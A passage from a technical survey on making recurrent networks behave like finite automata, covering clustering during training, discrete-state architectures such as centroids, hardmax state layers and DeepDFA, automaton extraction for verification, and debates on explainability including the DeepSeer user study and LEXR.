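Merrill and Tsilivis varied only the length of training. Their Elman networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on separate development data within one or two passes over the training set, but the researchers kept training them for about 20 more. They then extracted automata from the networks at different stages of training by merging similar states.

For Tomita's sixth language, the network had perfect development accuracy after both 2 and 20 training passes, but extraction from the later version needed far fewer example strings to find a correct automaton. For the first six Tomita languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, with some sudden rises. The seventh language was an exception, and even at the end of training the method found its smallest automaton in only three of five attempts.

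This comparison holds accuracy fixed, so the improvement cannot simply reflect fewer errors on the development data. It takes roughly ten times as many passes, with no measured loss of accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis tried it only on the Tomita languages.

They suggest that training may keep increasing the weights after the network stops making errors, because larger weights make correct answers more confident. They confirmed that their networks' weights grew. Larger weights mean more saturation, and a fully saturated tanh network has only finitely many hidden states, because each unit is either 1 or −1.

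In the one-unit network with recurrent weight 3, doubling both weights reduces the factor for small disturbances during a run of 0s from 0.03 to about 0.00015. In the network with recurrent weight 0.9, doubling them raises the recurrent weight to 1.8, and h then settles near 0.93 or −0.93 instead of drifting to 0. The drift to 0 stops as soon as the recurrent weight exceeds 1, so further training that increases this weight could repair a failure on long words that did not show up on the development data.

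Saturation also helps justify merging by similarity. If two saturated vectors of 100 units differ in at least one sign, their cosine similarity is at most 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Merrill and Tsilivis usually merged vectors only if their similarity was above 0.99, so in fully saturated networks this rule can never merge different vectors. They also prove a version of this result for partly saturated networks. With this threshold and 100 units, it applies if each vector, scaled to length 1, lies within about 0.029 of its saturated version.

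van Rossem and Saxe provide evidence from another direction. They varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights on their odd-even task. Every network fitted its training data, but hidden states merged only with enough data and small enough initial weights, as their model predicts. At the point where they merged, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50 to 100 per cent. The initial weights are thus another setting that an engineer can change, apparently without losing accuracy on the training data.

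Small initial weights and large final weights need not conflict. Small initial weights put hidden states close together early on, when training can still merge them, and later weight growth could keep the merged groups stable. Nobody seems to have tested this combined account. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and with tasks from random automata, but all the tasks were artificial.

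### Writing an automaton into the weights

If the desired automaton is known, an engineer can set the weights directly. Omlin and Giles (1996) propose this in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* because trained networks can deteriorate on long strings when their representations of automaton states are unstable. They use second-order networks, which multiply hidden units by inputs, so each symbol in effect has its own recurrent matrix. They prove that the constructed network classifies strings of any length correctly.

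The proof requires weights strong enough to keep the units near their extreme values. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles derived how the required strength depends on network size in the worst case. They also tested random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. The theory predicted that larger automata would need stronger weights, but almost the same strength was enough for all of them. The required strength does grow for some extreme automata that they constructed.

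An Elman network needs a different construction because it adds the contributions of the old hidden state and the new symbol instead of multiplying them. For example, in the automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd, the next state is "odd" if the old state is odd or the symbol is 1, but not both. No single unit can compute this from a weighted sum of the old state and the symbol, so one unit per automaton state is not enough.

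Muškardin and colleagues instead use one unit for every pair of state and symbol, in a construction similar to one that Alquézar and Sanfeliu published in 1995. The hidden vector is close to 1 at the unit for the transition just taken and close to −1 everywhere else. In the odd-even example, the four units stand for (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 1). Suppose the network has just read a 1 in the even state and now reads another 1:

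1. The active unit is (even, 1), which means that the automaton is now in the odd state.
2. The recurrent weights raise both units for the odd state and lower both units for the even state.
3. The input weights lower the two units for the symbol 0.
4. Only (odd, 1) still has a positive weighted sum, and tanh moves it towards 1 and the others towards −1.

A factor H sets the strength of the weights. In the simplest version, the correct unit has a weighted sum of H/2 and every other unit has −H/2 or less, so a larger H saturates the units more.

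This construction gives one cluster for each pair of state and symbol, so it needs more units than the automaton has states, and several clusters can represent the same state. An automaton with 10 states and 6 symbols needs 60 units, which is manageable. One with 5 states and the 20,995-word vocabulary of a film review collection would need about 105,000.

### Disturbing and retraining the constructed networks

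In their 2023 experiment, Muškardin and colleagues used such networks as starting points for training. A perfect network has almost nothing to learn, so they first added random noise to its weights. The three settings paired H = 1.5, 2 and 3 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. They then trained the networks and kept the 95 that had 100 per cent accuracy.

The next table compares these networks with the 1,350 trained from random weights. It gives the share of networks for which each method found a perfect clustering. Again, n is the size of the smallest automaton.

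| Method | From random weights | From disturbed automata |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, with labels | 91% | 97% |
| k-means, k = 2n | 15% | 40% |
| k-means, k = 4n | 32% | 75% |
| k-means, k = 6n | 47% | 95% |
| k-means, k = 8n | 58% | 95% |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 | 27% | 84% |
| DBSCAN, ε = 1.5 | 47% | 44% |
| mean shift, window α/4 | 96% | 98% |

With 8n clusters, k-means was perfect for 90 of the 95 networks. It was nearly perfect for the other five, with a weighted ambiguity of at most 0.0006, compared with a maximum of 0.67 for the networks trained from random weights. K-means did just as well with 6n clusters. This fits the construction, because the automata had at most six symbols and so at most 6n state-symbol pairs.

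Mean shift gives a stronger result here than in the larger experiment. With the window α/4, it found 25 clusters on average, compared with 136 for the networks trained from random weights. Its good scores therefore do not come from splitting the data into tiny groups. The languages in this experiment have about 28 state-symbol pairs on average, so the clusters are probably the ones created by the construction.

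The experiment provides little evidence that training creates clusters. The noise was only about 3 to 7 per cent of H, so the networks started close to a solution, and training may mainly have preserved what was already there. The scores were measured after retraining, so they do not show how much it improved the networks.

The two columns differ in more than the starting weights. All 95 networks had perfect accuracy, while the 1,350 only had to reach 80 per cent. The 95 were Elman networks with one layer of tanh units, while the larger set included LSTMs, GRUs, two-layer networks and ReLU networks, which had the least clear clusters. A fair comparison would mean training the same tanh networks from random weights on the same languages and keeping only those with perfect accuracy. Some of the difference would probably remain, but the table doesn't show how much.

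The main drawback is that an engineer must know the automaton in advance and, as with any regular task, could then use it instead of a network. Starting from an automaton could still be worthwhile if it only approximates the task and training has to add the rest. The 2023 experiment does not test this, because it trained each network on the language of the automaton already in its weights.

### A penalty on the update, tested on real words

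Ginn and colleagues stabilise hidden states by keeping the recurrent weights small. During training, they minimise

prediction error + λ × spectral norm,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They expect a small spectral norm to give the network attractors like those of a finite automaton. Some other penalties depend on a special layer of discrete states, which the next section covers.

The penalty can reduce the norm too much. If the spectral norm of a tanh network's recurrent matrix is below 1, reading the same symbols brings any two hidden states closer together, so the network gradually forgets everything except the recent symbols, as the network with weight 0.9 does. The penalty discourages large norms but does not force them below 1, and this forgetting matters less for single words than for sequences of a million symbols.

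This is the only method in this section with results on real language data. Ginn and colleagues tested it on inflection, pronunciation and the modernisation of historical spelling. The table gives the lowest and highest share of unseen words for which the machine's output was exactly right.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| inflection | 38% (Tagalog) | 99% (Chewa) |
| pronunciation | 6% (Korean) | 60% (Romanian) |
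| historical spelling | 21% (German) | 80% (Slovene) |

The low pronunciation scores partly reflect the reading direction, a problem that better clusters could not solve. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but a network that processes words from left to right must output the sound before it receives the next letter.

The extracted machines were also large. The one for Cebuano inflection had 280 states, while an equally accurate one built by hand had 30. Choosing the training and extraction settings took up to about a day on one graphics processor for the largest languages, compared with roughly 40 hours for an expert to build a machine by hand.

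Ginn and colleagues write that the penalty made extraction more reliable, but none of the three experiments in which they vary their method changes the penalty, so how much it contributes remains uncertain. One of the experiments found that, on the datasets they compared, training the network to produce each output symbol was not clearly better than training it only to accept or reject strings. The change in what the network predicts may therefore matter less than they first thought. The accuracy figures measure how well the extracted machines perform the task rather than how closely they match the networks.

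## Networks with discrete states built in

The training methods of the previous section encourage hidden states to cluster but do not force them to. A network can instead be built with a fixed list of states and have to be in or near one of them after every symbol, which removes the need for a clustering algorithm. If these states make up the network's entire memory and it is always in exactly one of them, the network is a finite automaton, but it is hard to train.

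### Why a hard choice has no useful gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so the output has to respond to slight changes, but a hard choice among states does not. Suppose a network gives three possible next states the scores 2, 1 and 0 and moves to the one with the highest score. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.9 does not affect which state the network moves to. Once that score passes 2, the network moves to the second state instead. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the gradient contains no information about whether the second state might have been the better choice.

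In 1993 Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth trained a network that rounds every hidden unit to one of two values after each step of reading a string. They added the rounding because the clusters of hidden states in ordinary networks drifted on long strings. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of the underlying smooth function, as if the network had not rounded anything.

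Rounding would stop the drift towards 0 in the one-unit network with weight 0.9. If the network rounded h to −1 or 1 after each step, reading a 0 at h = 1 would give tanh(0.9) = 0.716, which rounds to 1. The hidden state would stay at 1 through any number of 0s, and the network would have exactly two states. The gradient would be only approximate, because it is computed as if the network did not round.

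Sreerupa Das and Michael Mozer proposed a softer version in 1994. Their network treats each hidden vector as a noisy copy of one of a few states and moves it towards the states it most probably came from. A vector halfway between two states stays roughly halfway, so small changes still affect the output and the gradient is exact, but the network is not always in one of its discrete states.

### Learned centroids and a temperature

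Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, build a similar soft choice into modern architectures. Their network keeps a list of k learned vectors s₁, …, s_k, called centroids, each as long as the hidden vector. At every step an ordinary recurrent cell, such as a GRU, first computes a vector u. The network then scores each centroid by its dot product with u and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

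αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ).

This function is the softmax with temperature τ. The next hidden state is the weighted mean of the centroids, α₁s₁ + … + α_k s_k. Training adjusts the centroids together with all the other weights.

The table shows the weights for the scores 2, 1 and 0. The last column shows how fast the first weight rises with its own score.

| Temperature | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Rate of change |
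|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

At temperature 1, training has a clear gradient, but the next hidden state is a blend of all three centroids. At 0.1, the next hidden state nearly equals the first centroid, and the gradient has almost vanished.

Doubling every score sharpens the choice as much as halving the temperature does, and training can raise the scores by lengthening the centroids. This probably explains why Wang and Niepert's networks often made nearly certain choices even though they trained them at temperature 1.

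The main theorem is that, for networks without a separate cell state, such as GRUs, the state transitions become those of a DFA as the temperature approaches 0. If the network instead picks one centroid at random, with the weights as probabilities, it behaves exactly like a probabilistic automaton at any temperature.

At a fixed temperature τ above 0, equivalence with a DFA depends on the gaps between the scores. If the best of 50 centroids leads every other by at least 1, the other 49 have a total weight of at most 49 × e^(−1/τ). At temperature 0.1 this is 0.2 per cent, so the hidden state lands very close to the winning centroid. At temperature 1 the formula gives 18, which is useless as a bound because the weights sum to 1. The gap would have to be about 8.5 to keep the total weight of the others below 1 per cent. Equivalence for words of every length could be proved by checking a small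 region around each centroid, as with the clusters of the networks trained with noise.

To extract the automaton, Wang and Niepert run the network on its data, record the centroid with the highest weight after each symbol, and count how often each pair of state and symbol leads to each next state. For each pair, they keep only the most frequent next state. If the network behaved exactly like a DFA, each pair would have only one next state. Discarding the others therefore hides any deviations from DFA behavior, which a verifier would want to know about.

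They tested this on the Tomita languages with GRUs of 100 units and 50 centroids. For languages 1 to 4 and 7, the method recovered the smallest correct automaton, and the network used only as many of its 50 centroids as that automaton has states. Ordinary networks usually split an automaton state into several clusters. Languages 5 and 6, which require counting symbols in cycles of two or three, are missing from these results because the ordinary GRU did not reach perfect training accuracy on them within an hour. Training with centroids took about as long as training without them.

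### What harder choices cost

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, compared the weighted mean with two ways of choosing a single centroid. In the first, the network moves to the centroid with the highest weight. The second, the Gumbel method, adds random noise to the scores so that each centroid is chosen with probability equal to its weight, and trains with a smooth approximation of that choice. The table gives test errors for classifying film reviews and for recognising handwritten digits from 784 pixels read one at a time. All the networks with centroids are LSTMs with peepholes, extra connections that let the gates read the cell state.

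| Network | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| centroids, weighted mean | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| centroids, highest weight | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| centroids, Gumbel method | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The networks that used the weighted mean, the version least like an automaton, were slightly more accurate than ordinary LSTMs. The harder choices made the networks less accurate than ordinary LSTMs, especially on the digits.

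The theorem does not cover any network in this table, because an LSTM's cell state bypasses the centroids. On the digits, a GRU and a simple recurrent network with centroids had errors of 13.6 and 31.9 per cent. Recognising a digit from its pixels probably takes more memory than a position among a hundred centroids can provide.

Wang and colleagues regard the bypass as an advantage for some tasks. They trained LSTMs to recognise nested brackets up to depth 5 and tested them on deeper nesting. With 22,286 training sequences, the ordinary LSTM misclassified 54 per cent of test sequences at depth 20, while the LSTM with centroids and peepholes misclassified 2 per cent. The LSTM with centroids used one for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the nesting depth in its cell state.

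The peepholes may account for much of the improvement. Centroids without peepholes gave the same 54 per cent at depth 20 and were worse than the ordinary LSTM at depth 5, with an error of 4.4 per cent against 0.2. A test with palindromes better separates the effects of the two changes. On sequences of up to 100 symbols, the error was 31.2 per cent for the ordinary LSTM, 28.4 with peepholes alone, 28.0 with centroids alone and 10.5 with both.

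Storing depth in the cell state complicates verification, because the two centroids alone do not form a two-state automaton that meets the abstraction conditions. Two words can lead to the same centroid with different depths, and the same continuation can then give different answers.

### A state layer and the search for the smallest automaton

Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024), in *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, use a simpler design in which no information can bypass the discrete states. A hidden layer reads the current symbol and the previous step's state vector, which has one component for each possible automaton state. Two further layers compute the output and the next state vector, and only the state vector passes to the next step.

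During training, a softmax computes the state vector, so the network can be partly in several states. After training, a function called hardmax sets the largest component to 1 and all others to 0. With k states and m input symbols, the network can then receive only k × m combinations of state and symbol, and running it for one step on each gives its complete automaton. With five states and ten input symbols, this takes 50 steps.

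The soft and the hard version must agree, or training the first would not help the second. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus a penalty,

−C × log(largest component of the state vector).

Without the factor C, the penalty is 0.41 for a largest component of 0.67 and 0.00005 for one of 0.99995. Aichernig and colleagues set C to 0.001 in most experiments. They expect the penalty to push the largest component toward 1, so that the network is clearly in one state, and to keep the number of states small. Only the first effect follows from the formula, because the penalty is zero whenever the largest component is 1, however many states the network uses.

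Aichernig and colleagues use this network only to learn an automaton, not to predict new data, so they train it on all the available data and hold none back for testing. Training stops when the hard version reproduces every recorded output. They then read the automaton from the hard version's runs on the same data, so the automaton lacks any transition that the data never use.

Their first version, from 2022, had to be given the correct number of states. The 2024 version searches for it, starting from a tree built from the recorded sequences. One of their examples is a server that answers "ping" with an error until a client connects and with "pong" afterwards. Three recordings of three requests each form a tree with nine nodes. A machine with one state per node reproduces the recordings, so nine states are enough, though the server needs only two.

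The search then works as follows:

1. Train a network with as many states as the tree has nodes.
2. Extract the automaton and merge states that no future input can distinguish.
3. If the result is smaller than the best automaton so far, train a new network with only that many states and repeat.
4. Stop when a new network gives an automaton of the same size again.

The method makes up to ten attempts to fit a network to the data. Deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits given data is NP-complete, so the method cannot be expected to always find the smallest automaton that fits.

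Aichernig and colleagues tested it on the Tomita languages and on three Bluetooth Low Energy devices, whose connection procedure they modelled with ten inputs. They used either the queries and tests that L* had produced while learning the same system or random sequences as data. The next table shows how many of ten searches found exactly the correct automaton.

| System | States | Data from L* | Random data |
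|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Bluetooth CYBLE-416045-02 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Bluetooth CC2650 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Bluetooth nRF52832 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

For the Tomita languages, every unsuccessful search ended without a confirmed automaton, so the user would at least have known that it had failed. Raising the maximum number of training passes from 100 to 200 increased the number of successful searches with L* data from 1 to 8 for the fifth language and from 6 to 10 for the seventh.

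The failures on the Bluetooth devices are more serious because most of them produced a wrong automaton that fitted the data perfectly. With L* data for the CC2650, nine searches ended with an automaton of 6 or 7 states instead of 5. With random data, three automata for the CYBLE device and one for the CC2650 had the right number of states but wrong transitions. More data could have ruled these automata out, but the search also missed a five-state automaton that fitted the L* data for the CC2650. A slower version trains all ten networks in every round and keeps the smallest automaton. It was right in 7 of 10 searches, gave six states in one and reached no confirmed result in two. The average time rose from 57 minutes to 3 hours 41 minutes.

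The oversized first network takes up much of the computing time. Random data for the nRF52832, a device with five states, gave trees of about 14,000 nodes. Starting from a guess of 100 states instead reduced one search from three hours to 11 minutes, but the first network was then no longer guaranteed to be large enough.

RPNI, an older algorithm that merges nodes of the tree directly, took at most a fifth of a second on average. It was usually correct on the random Tomita data. On the random Bluetooth data, its automata shared 49, 71 and 85 per cent of their transitions with the correct ones, compared with 95, 96 and 100 per cent for the networks (excluding searches without a confirmed result). The network therefore seems to fill gaps in sparse data better. Aichernig and colleagues recommend L* instead if someone can query the device reliably.

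### Transition matrices trained by gradient descent

A network can also have no hidden layer and consist only of an automaton with adjustable probabilities. Del Pozo Romero and Lago-Fernández worked on learning automata by gradient descent in 2023. *DeepDFA*, by Umili and Capobianco, gives each symbol a matrix in which row q lists the probabilities of moving from state q to each state. The hidden state is a row vector with the probability of being in each state. Reading a symbol multiplies this vector by the symbol's matrix, and a second set of weights gives the probability that each state accepts. If every matrix row has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the network is a DFA.

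A softmax with a temperature produces the rows and can push them towards that form. But until a row is exactly hard, small errors add up, because multiplying by a matrix never corrects them. For example, in the automaton for words that contain a 1, a 0 should leave the start state unchanged. If it does so with probability 0.99 and leads to the accepting state with probability 0.01, then after 69 zeros the probability of still being in the start state is just below one half, and the network wrongly accepts the word. Rounding the row gives the correct automaton for every length. The network of Aichernig and colleagues can reduce such errors even in its soft form, because it computes a new softmax at every step, which can make the leading state more certain again.

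Umili and Capobianco start at temperature 1 and multiply it by 0.999 after every pass through the data. They write that the model becomes a DFA during training, with no difference left between the network and the automaton. But with at most 200 passes, the temperature only falls to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, where scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first state a weight of only 0.72. Most of the sharpening must therefore come from the scores growing further apart. At the end they extract the automaton at the lowest temperature, where the network is practically identical to it. They also report that the soft and the rounded network have the same accuracy from about temperature 0.8 onwards, but equal accuracy on test words does not show that the two agree on every word.

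The automata had 100 per cent accuracy and the correct number of states in all five runs on all seven Tomita languages, with training words of up to 30 symbols and test words of 90. The next table covers random automata over three symbols. The exact method translates the task into a logical formula for a solver, and the extraction method is that of Weiss and colleagues, applied to ordinary recurrent networks.

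| States when generated | DeepDFA: accuracy | DeepDFA: states | Extraction: accuracy | Extraction: states | Exact method: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10.6 | 97.4% | 296 | 100% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18.7 | 69.5% | 390 | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 28.0 | 61.7% | 373 | out of memory |

Some of the generated automata have redundant states, so a correct automaton can have fewer states than the first column lists. The figures for DeepDFA and extraction are averages over the best five of ten runs, which makes both methods look more reliable than they are.

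DeepDFA also tolerates wrong labels. When Umili and Capobianco changed 1 per cent of the labels, the exact method ran out of memory on five of the seven Tomita languages, because no small automaton fits the errors. DeepDFA found an automaton of the correct size every time, and on the fifth language it tolerated up to 15 per cent wrong labels. The network of Aichernig and colleagues would have trouble with such data, since its training succeeds only if it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

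DeepDFA needs spare states during training. For an automaton generated with 20 states, it worked best when given at least 70, and a standard algorithm then removed the redundant ones. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of states and in proportion to the size of the alphabet. A model with ten states and two symbols needs 220 weights, fewer than a tenth of what the smallest LSTMs and GRUs in the comparison used. A model with a hundred states and the 20,995-word vocabulary of a film review collection would need about 210 million. The design also cannot learn that two words are similar, because each word has its own matrix.

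Other researchers construct such networks to simulate automata exactly, as Omlin and Giles did in the 1990s. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) covers both simulating alternating automata exactly and learning them, and cites similar constructions from 2025 for deterministic and probabilistic automata. An alternating automaton can require several paths to all accept, whereas a nondeterministic one needs only one. Alternating automata recognise only regular languages but can be far smaller than a DFA for the same language.

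### Discrete layers for a finished network

All these networks learn their discrete states from scratch, which may not work for harder tasks. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) report that they could not train networks with discrete memory to play Atari games well, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the games. They therefore train an ordinary network first and then make its memory discrete.

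They do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1, so eight units allow 6,561 codes. Koul and colleagues call this a quantized bottleneck. In the backward pass they treat the rounding as if it changed nothing, a technique known as the straight-through estimator. Before rounding, each unit applies the function

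φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat around x = 0. An ordinary tanh is steepest there, so its units would rarely settle on the value 0.

The method runs the trained network, records its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation, and trains one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. It then inserts both autoencoders into the network, so that the hidden state and the features each pass through their own autoencoder at every step. If the reconstruction errors harm performance, the method trains the altered network further to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Koul and colleagues found this more stable than training it to reproduce only the action the original chose.

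The last stage is to run the altered network, list the codes that occur and record every observed transition in a table. Standard minimisation then merges redundant states, and observations with identical effects become one symbol. For a network that played Pong perfectly, the resulting Moore machine had three memory states and ten observations.

They also tested the method on small artificial tasks in which an agent must infer a hidden mode from observations, from counting time steps or from both. The altered networks performed perfectly in every setting but one. The exception scored 98 per cent, using four code units for the memory and four for the observations. That network still performed perfectly with either autoencoder alone, so the loss came from the two reconstruction errors combined.

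The automaton describes the altered network and only approximates the original. Replacing the original with the altered network would remove that problem, but the table would still contain only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. Also, the machine's ten observations in Pong are codes that a neural network computes from images. A proof about the machine can show what happens after code 7, for example, but which images produce that code must be established separately.

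*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the method does not depend on how the original network learned its task. Carr, Jansen and Topcu also use the method to obtain their finite-state controllers. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses an adapted version of L* to look for discrete structure in recordings of a robot's camera images and movements.

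### When the automaton is the network

An automaton from one of these designs matches the network exactly, rather than approximating it, only if three conditions hold. First, the network's whole memory must pass through the discrete states. Second, the network in use must select exactly one state at each step, or come close enough for a proof that covers the region around each state. Third, the transition table must be built by trying every state with every symbol, because recorded runs may miss some pairs.

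| Design | Relation of the automaton to the network in use | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| hidden units rounded to two values | identical if the table is complete | an exact gradient |
| centroids with a weighted mean | approximate, except in the limit of temperature 0 | a finite set of hidden states |
| centroids in an LSTM | incomplete, because the cell state bypasses the centroids | a finite memory |
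| state layer with hardmax | identical if the table is complete | tolerance of wrong data, and fast training |
| one matrix per symbol | practically identical at the lowest temperature | large vocabularies, and similarity between symbols |
| quantized bottlenecks | identical to the altered network if the table is complete, approximate for the original | some accuracy, and a direct link to the original network |

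Completing the table often takes little compute. In a network with a state layer, the possible states are known in advance, so a program can run one step for each pair of state and symbol. With quantized bottlenecks, it can start from the initial memory code, apply every observation code, and do the same from each new memory code until no more appear. Eight units for the memory and eight for the observations allow about 43 million pairs, which is still feasible. Each additional unit triples the number of pairs, so larger codes may make this infeasible.

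A hard choice also avoids most of the rounding problems found in other proofs, because each step returns the memory exactly to one of the listed states, so errors cannot build up over a long word. Rounding matters only if the two highest scores for some state and symbol are almost equal, or if a code unit is very close to its rounding threshold. The network may then enter different states on different hardware. To check for this, the program can record the smallest such gap while filling in the table and compare it with the largest possible rounding error.

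## Does an automaton inside the network make it explainable?

A computer can check a complete table of states and transitions, but a person reading it may still not understand the network. Explainability by design aims to make the model itself readable so that people can understand it, and adding a state layer to a network is one attempt at this. Explanation after the fact adds something easier to follow to a finished model, such as a simpler model that imitates it. An automaton that L* extracts from an ordinary network is an explanation of this second kind.

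### Rudin's case and the main reply

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a predictive model that is too complicated for a human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model provides its reasoning for each prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She expects explanations of black boxes to perpetuate bad practices and thinks they could cause catastrophic harm. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

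*SIDEs* (2024) also reports her claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary. This argument applies well to automata, since an exact automaton can replace the network, while an inexact one gives wrong answers on some words without showing which.

*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* discusses the related rationalisation objection, which holds that a separate explanation system works completely differently from the original and so may offer a plausible story instead of the real reasons. An automaton learned only from a network's outputs is open to this objection. The objection is weaker if the automaton's states are groups of the network's own hidden states, because each step of the automaton then corresponds to a step of the network.

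The main reply is that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false, such as the model of a gas whose molecules take up no space. Falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, so *SIDEs* proposes to evaluate whether it is a successful idealisation or a deceptive one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues on practical grounds that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen also ask what people should do if explanations after the fact do not work and interpretable models cannot scale to large general-purpose systems.

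Whether an automaton is a good idealisation depends on its use. Suppose it leaves out an error that the network makes on one word in a million. This simplification helps someone who wants a general idea of what the network does, but could be disastrous for someone using the automaton to show that the error never occurs.

### What clusters are supposed to contribute

In their 2024 paper, Muškardin and colleagues call the verification of recurrent networks their ultimate goal. They also repeat their plan to make clusters likely to form, through both training and architecture, "enabling explainability-by-design". They do not explain how clusters would lead to explainability, but the argument seems to need five premises:

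1. Training or architecture can make a network's hidden states form clusters.
2. Each cluster has a meaning that a person can put into words.
3. The automaton built from the clusters behaves like the network.
4. The automaton is small enough to read.
5. The network still does its task well.

On small regular tasks, researchers have made clusters form without losing accuracy, and some designs give an exact automaton. There is much less evidence on whether people can name the clusters and read the automaton. Muškardin and colleagues want to keep the number of clusters small, but the reason they give is to make later analyses efficient. An automaton small enough to analyze efficiently can still be far too large for a person to read.

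### Can a person say what a cluster means?

Every state of a smallest automaton has an exact meaning, which is the set of endings that lead to acceptance from that state. Sometimes this meaning is easy to state. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network for base 4 addition, a cluster can stand for a digit and a carry. But Muškardin and colleagues mostly used random automata, and most states of a random automaton with 12 states probably have no description shorter than the automaton itself. A network can therefore have a perfect clustering whose clusters have no simple description.

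Language tasks have no correct automaton to give the states meanings, so researchers have to find labels in the data. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that classify text. It runs the network on its training texts, compresses the recorded hidden states to 20 dimensions and sorts them into 40 clusters. A diagram shows the clusters as states and the observed moves between them as arrows. Clicking on a state shows the words and phrases that most often lead to it.

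In one example, a network classifies online comments as positive or negative. One state is associated with words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the network predicted negative on 89 per cent of visits to it. Labelling the state with these words is useful but incomplete, because the label describes the latest words, while a hidden state is meant to store whatever matters from earlier in the text.

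Wang and colleagues tested the tool with 28 graduate students. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs and showing which words count for or against each class. Each student worked with a GRU network that either detected insincere questions on Quora or sorted news articles by topic. The students had 30 minutes to explore the network and write down what they had learned, then 10 minutes to explain five of its errors.

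| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| reasonable explanations of the five errors, average | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| words correctly blamed for errors, average | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| words wrongly blamed for errors, average | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| mental demand from 1 to 7, median | 5 | 4 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and the two groups took about the same time. DeepSeer users also noticed a different kind of error. One student reported that the word "football" led the network to predict sports, but that "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it got stuck. No LIME user described an error as a sequence like this, which is unsurprising because LIME treats words separately.

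The study is good evidence that the whole tool helps, but it cannot show how much the automaton contributes. DeepSeer users also saw lists of common text patterns and the network's prediction after every word. All 14 found these running predictions useful, compared with 11 for the state diagram. Running predictions don't require clusters, only applying the output function o to every hidden state. Two of the researchers decided which explanations of the errors were correct by inspecting the training data and the hidden states, which could favour the tool that displays hidden states. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing DeepSeer with versions that lack some of its features, which would separate the effects of those features.

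The results support the idealisation reply to Rudin in one respect, since the diagram helped DeepSeer users even though it did not always match the network. On test data, the 40-state model gave the same answer as the network for 97 per cent of the Quora questions but only 86 per cent of the news articles, yet users explained an average of 4.3 errors on both tasks. The agreement figures seem to measure only whether a cluster determines the answer, because the model consists of the compression and the clusters, without the arrows.

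### How large an automaton can a person read?

The automata in the previous sections range from three memory states for Pong to more than a thousand for film reviews. DeepSeer used 40 states because fewer reduced agreement with the network and more hardly improved it. Even with 40 states, 4 of the 14 students found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming.

*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) argues that automata are the wrong form of explanation, because an automaton describes how to compute a language rather than what the language is, and extraction methods tend to produce automata with hundreds of states and transitions. The paper's tool, LEXR, instead searches for a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "eventually a, and b immediately after it", which describes all words that contain ab.

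LEXR also lets the user ask about part of the network's behaviour. The user writes a query as a temporal formula, and LEXR searches for a second temporal formula that describes which of the words covered by the query the network accepts. A solver finds the smallest formula that fits the examples so far. LEXR then tests it on random words, using the same sample-size rule as Mayr and colleagues, and adds any counterexample to the examples.

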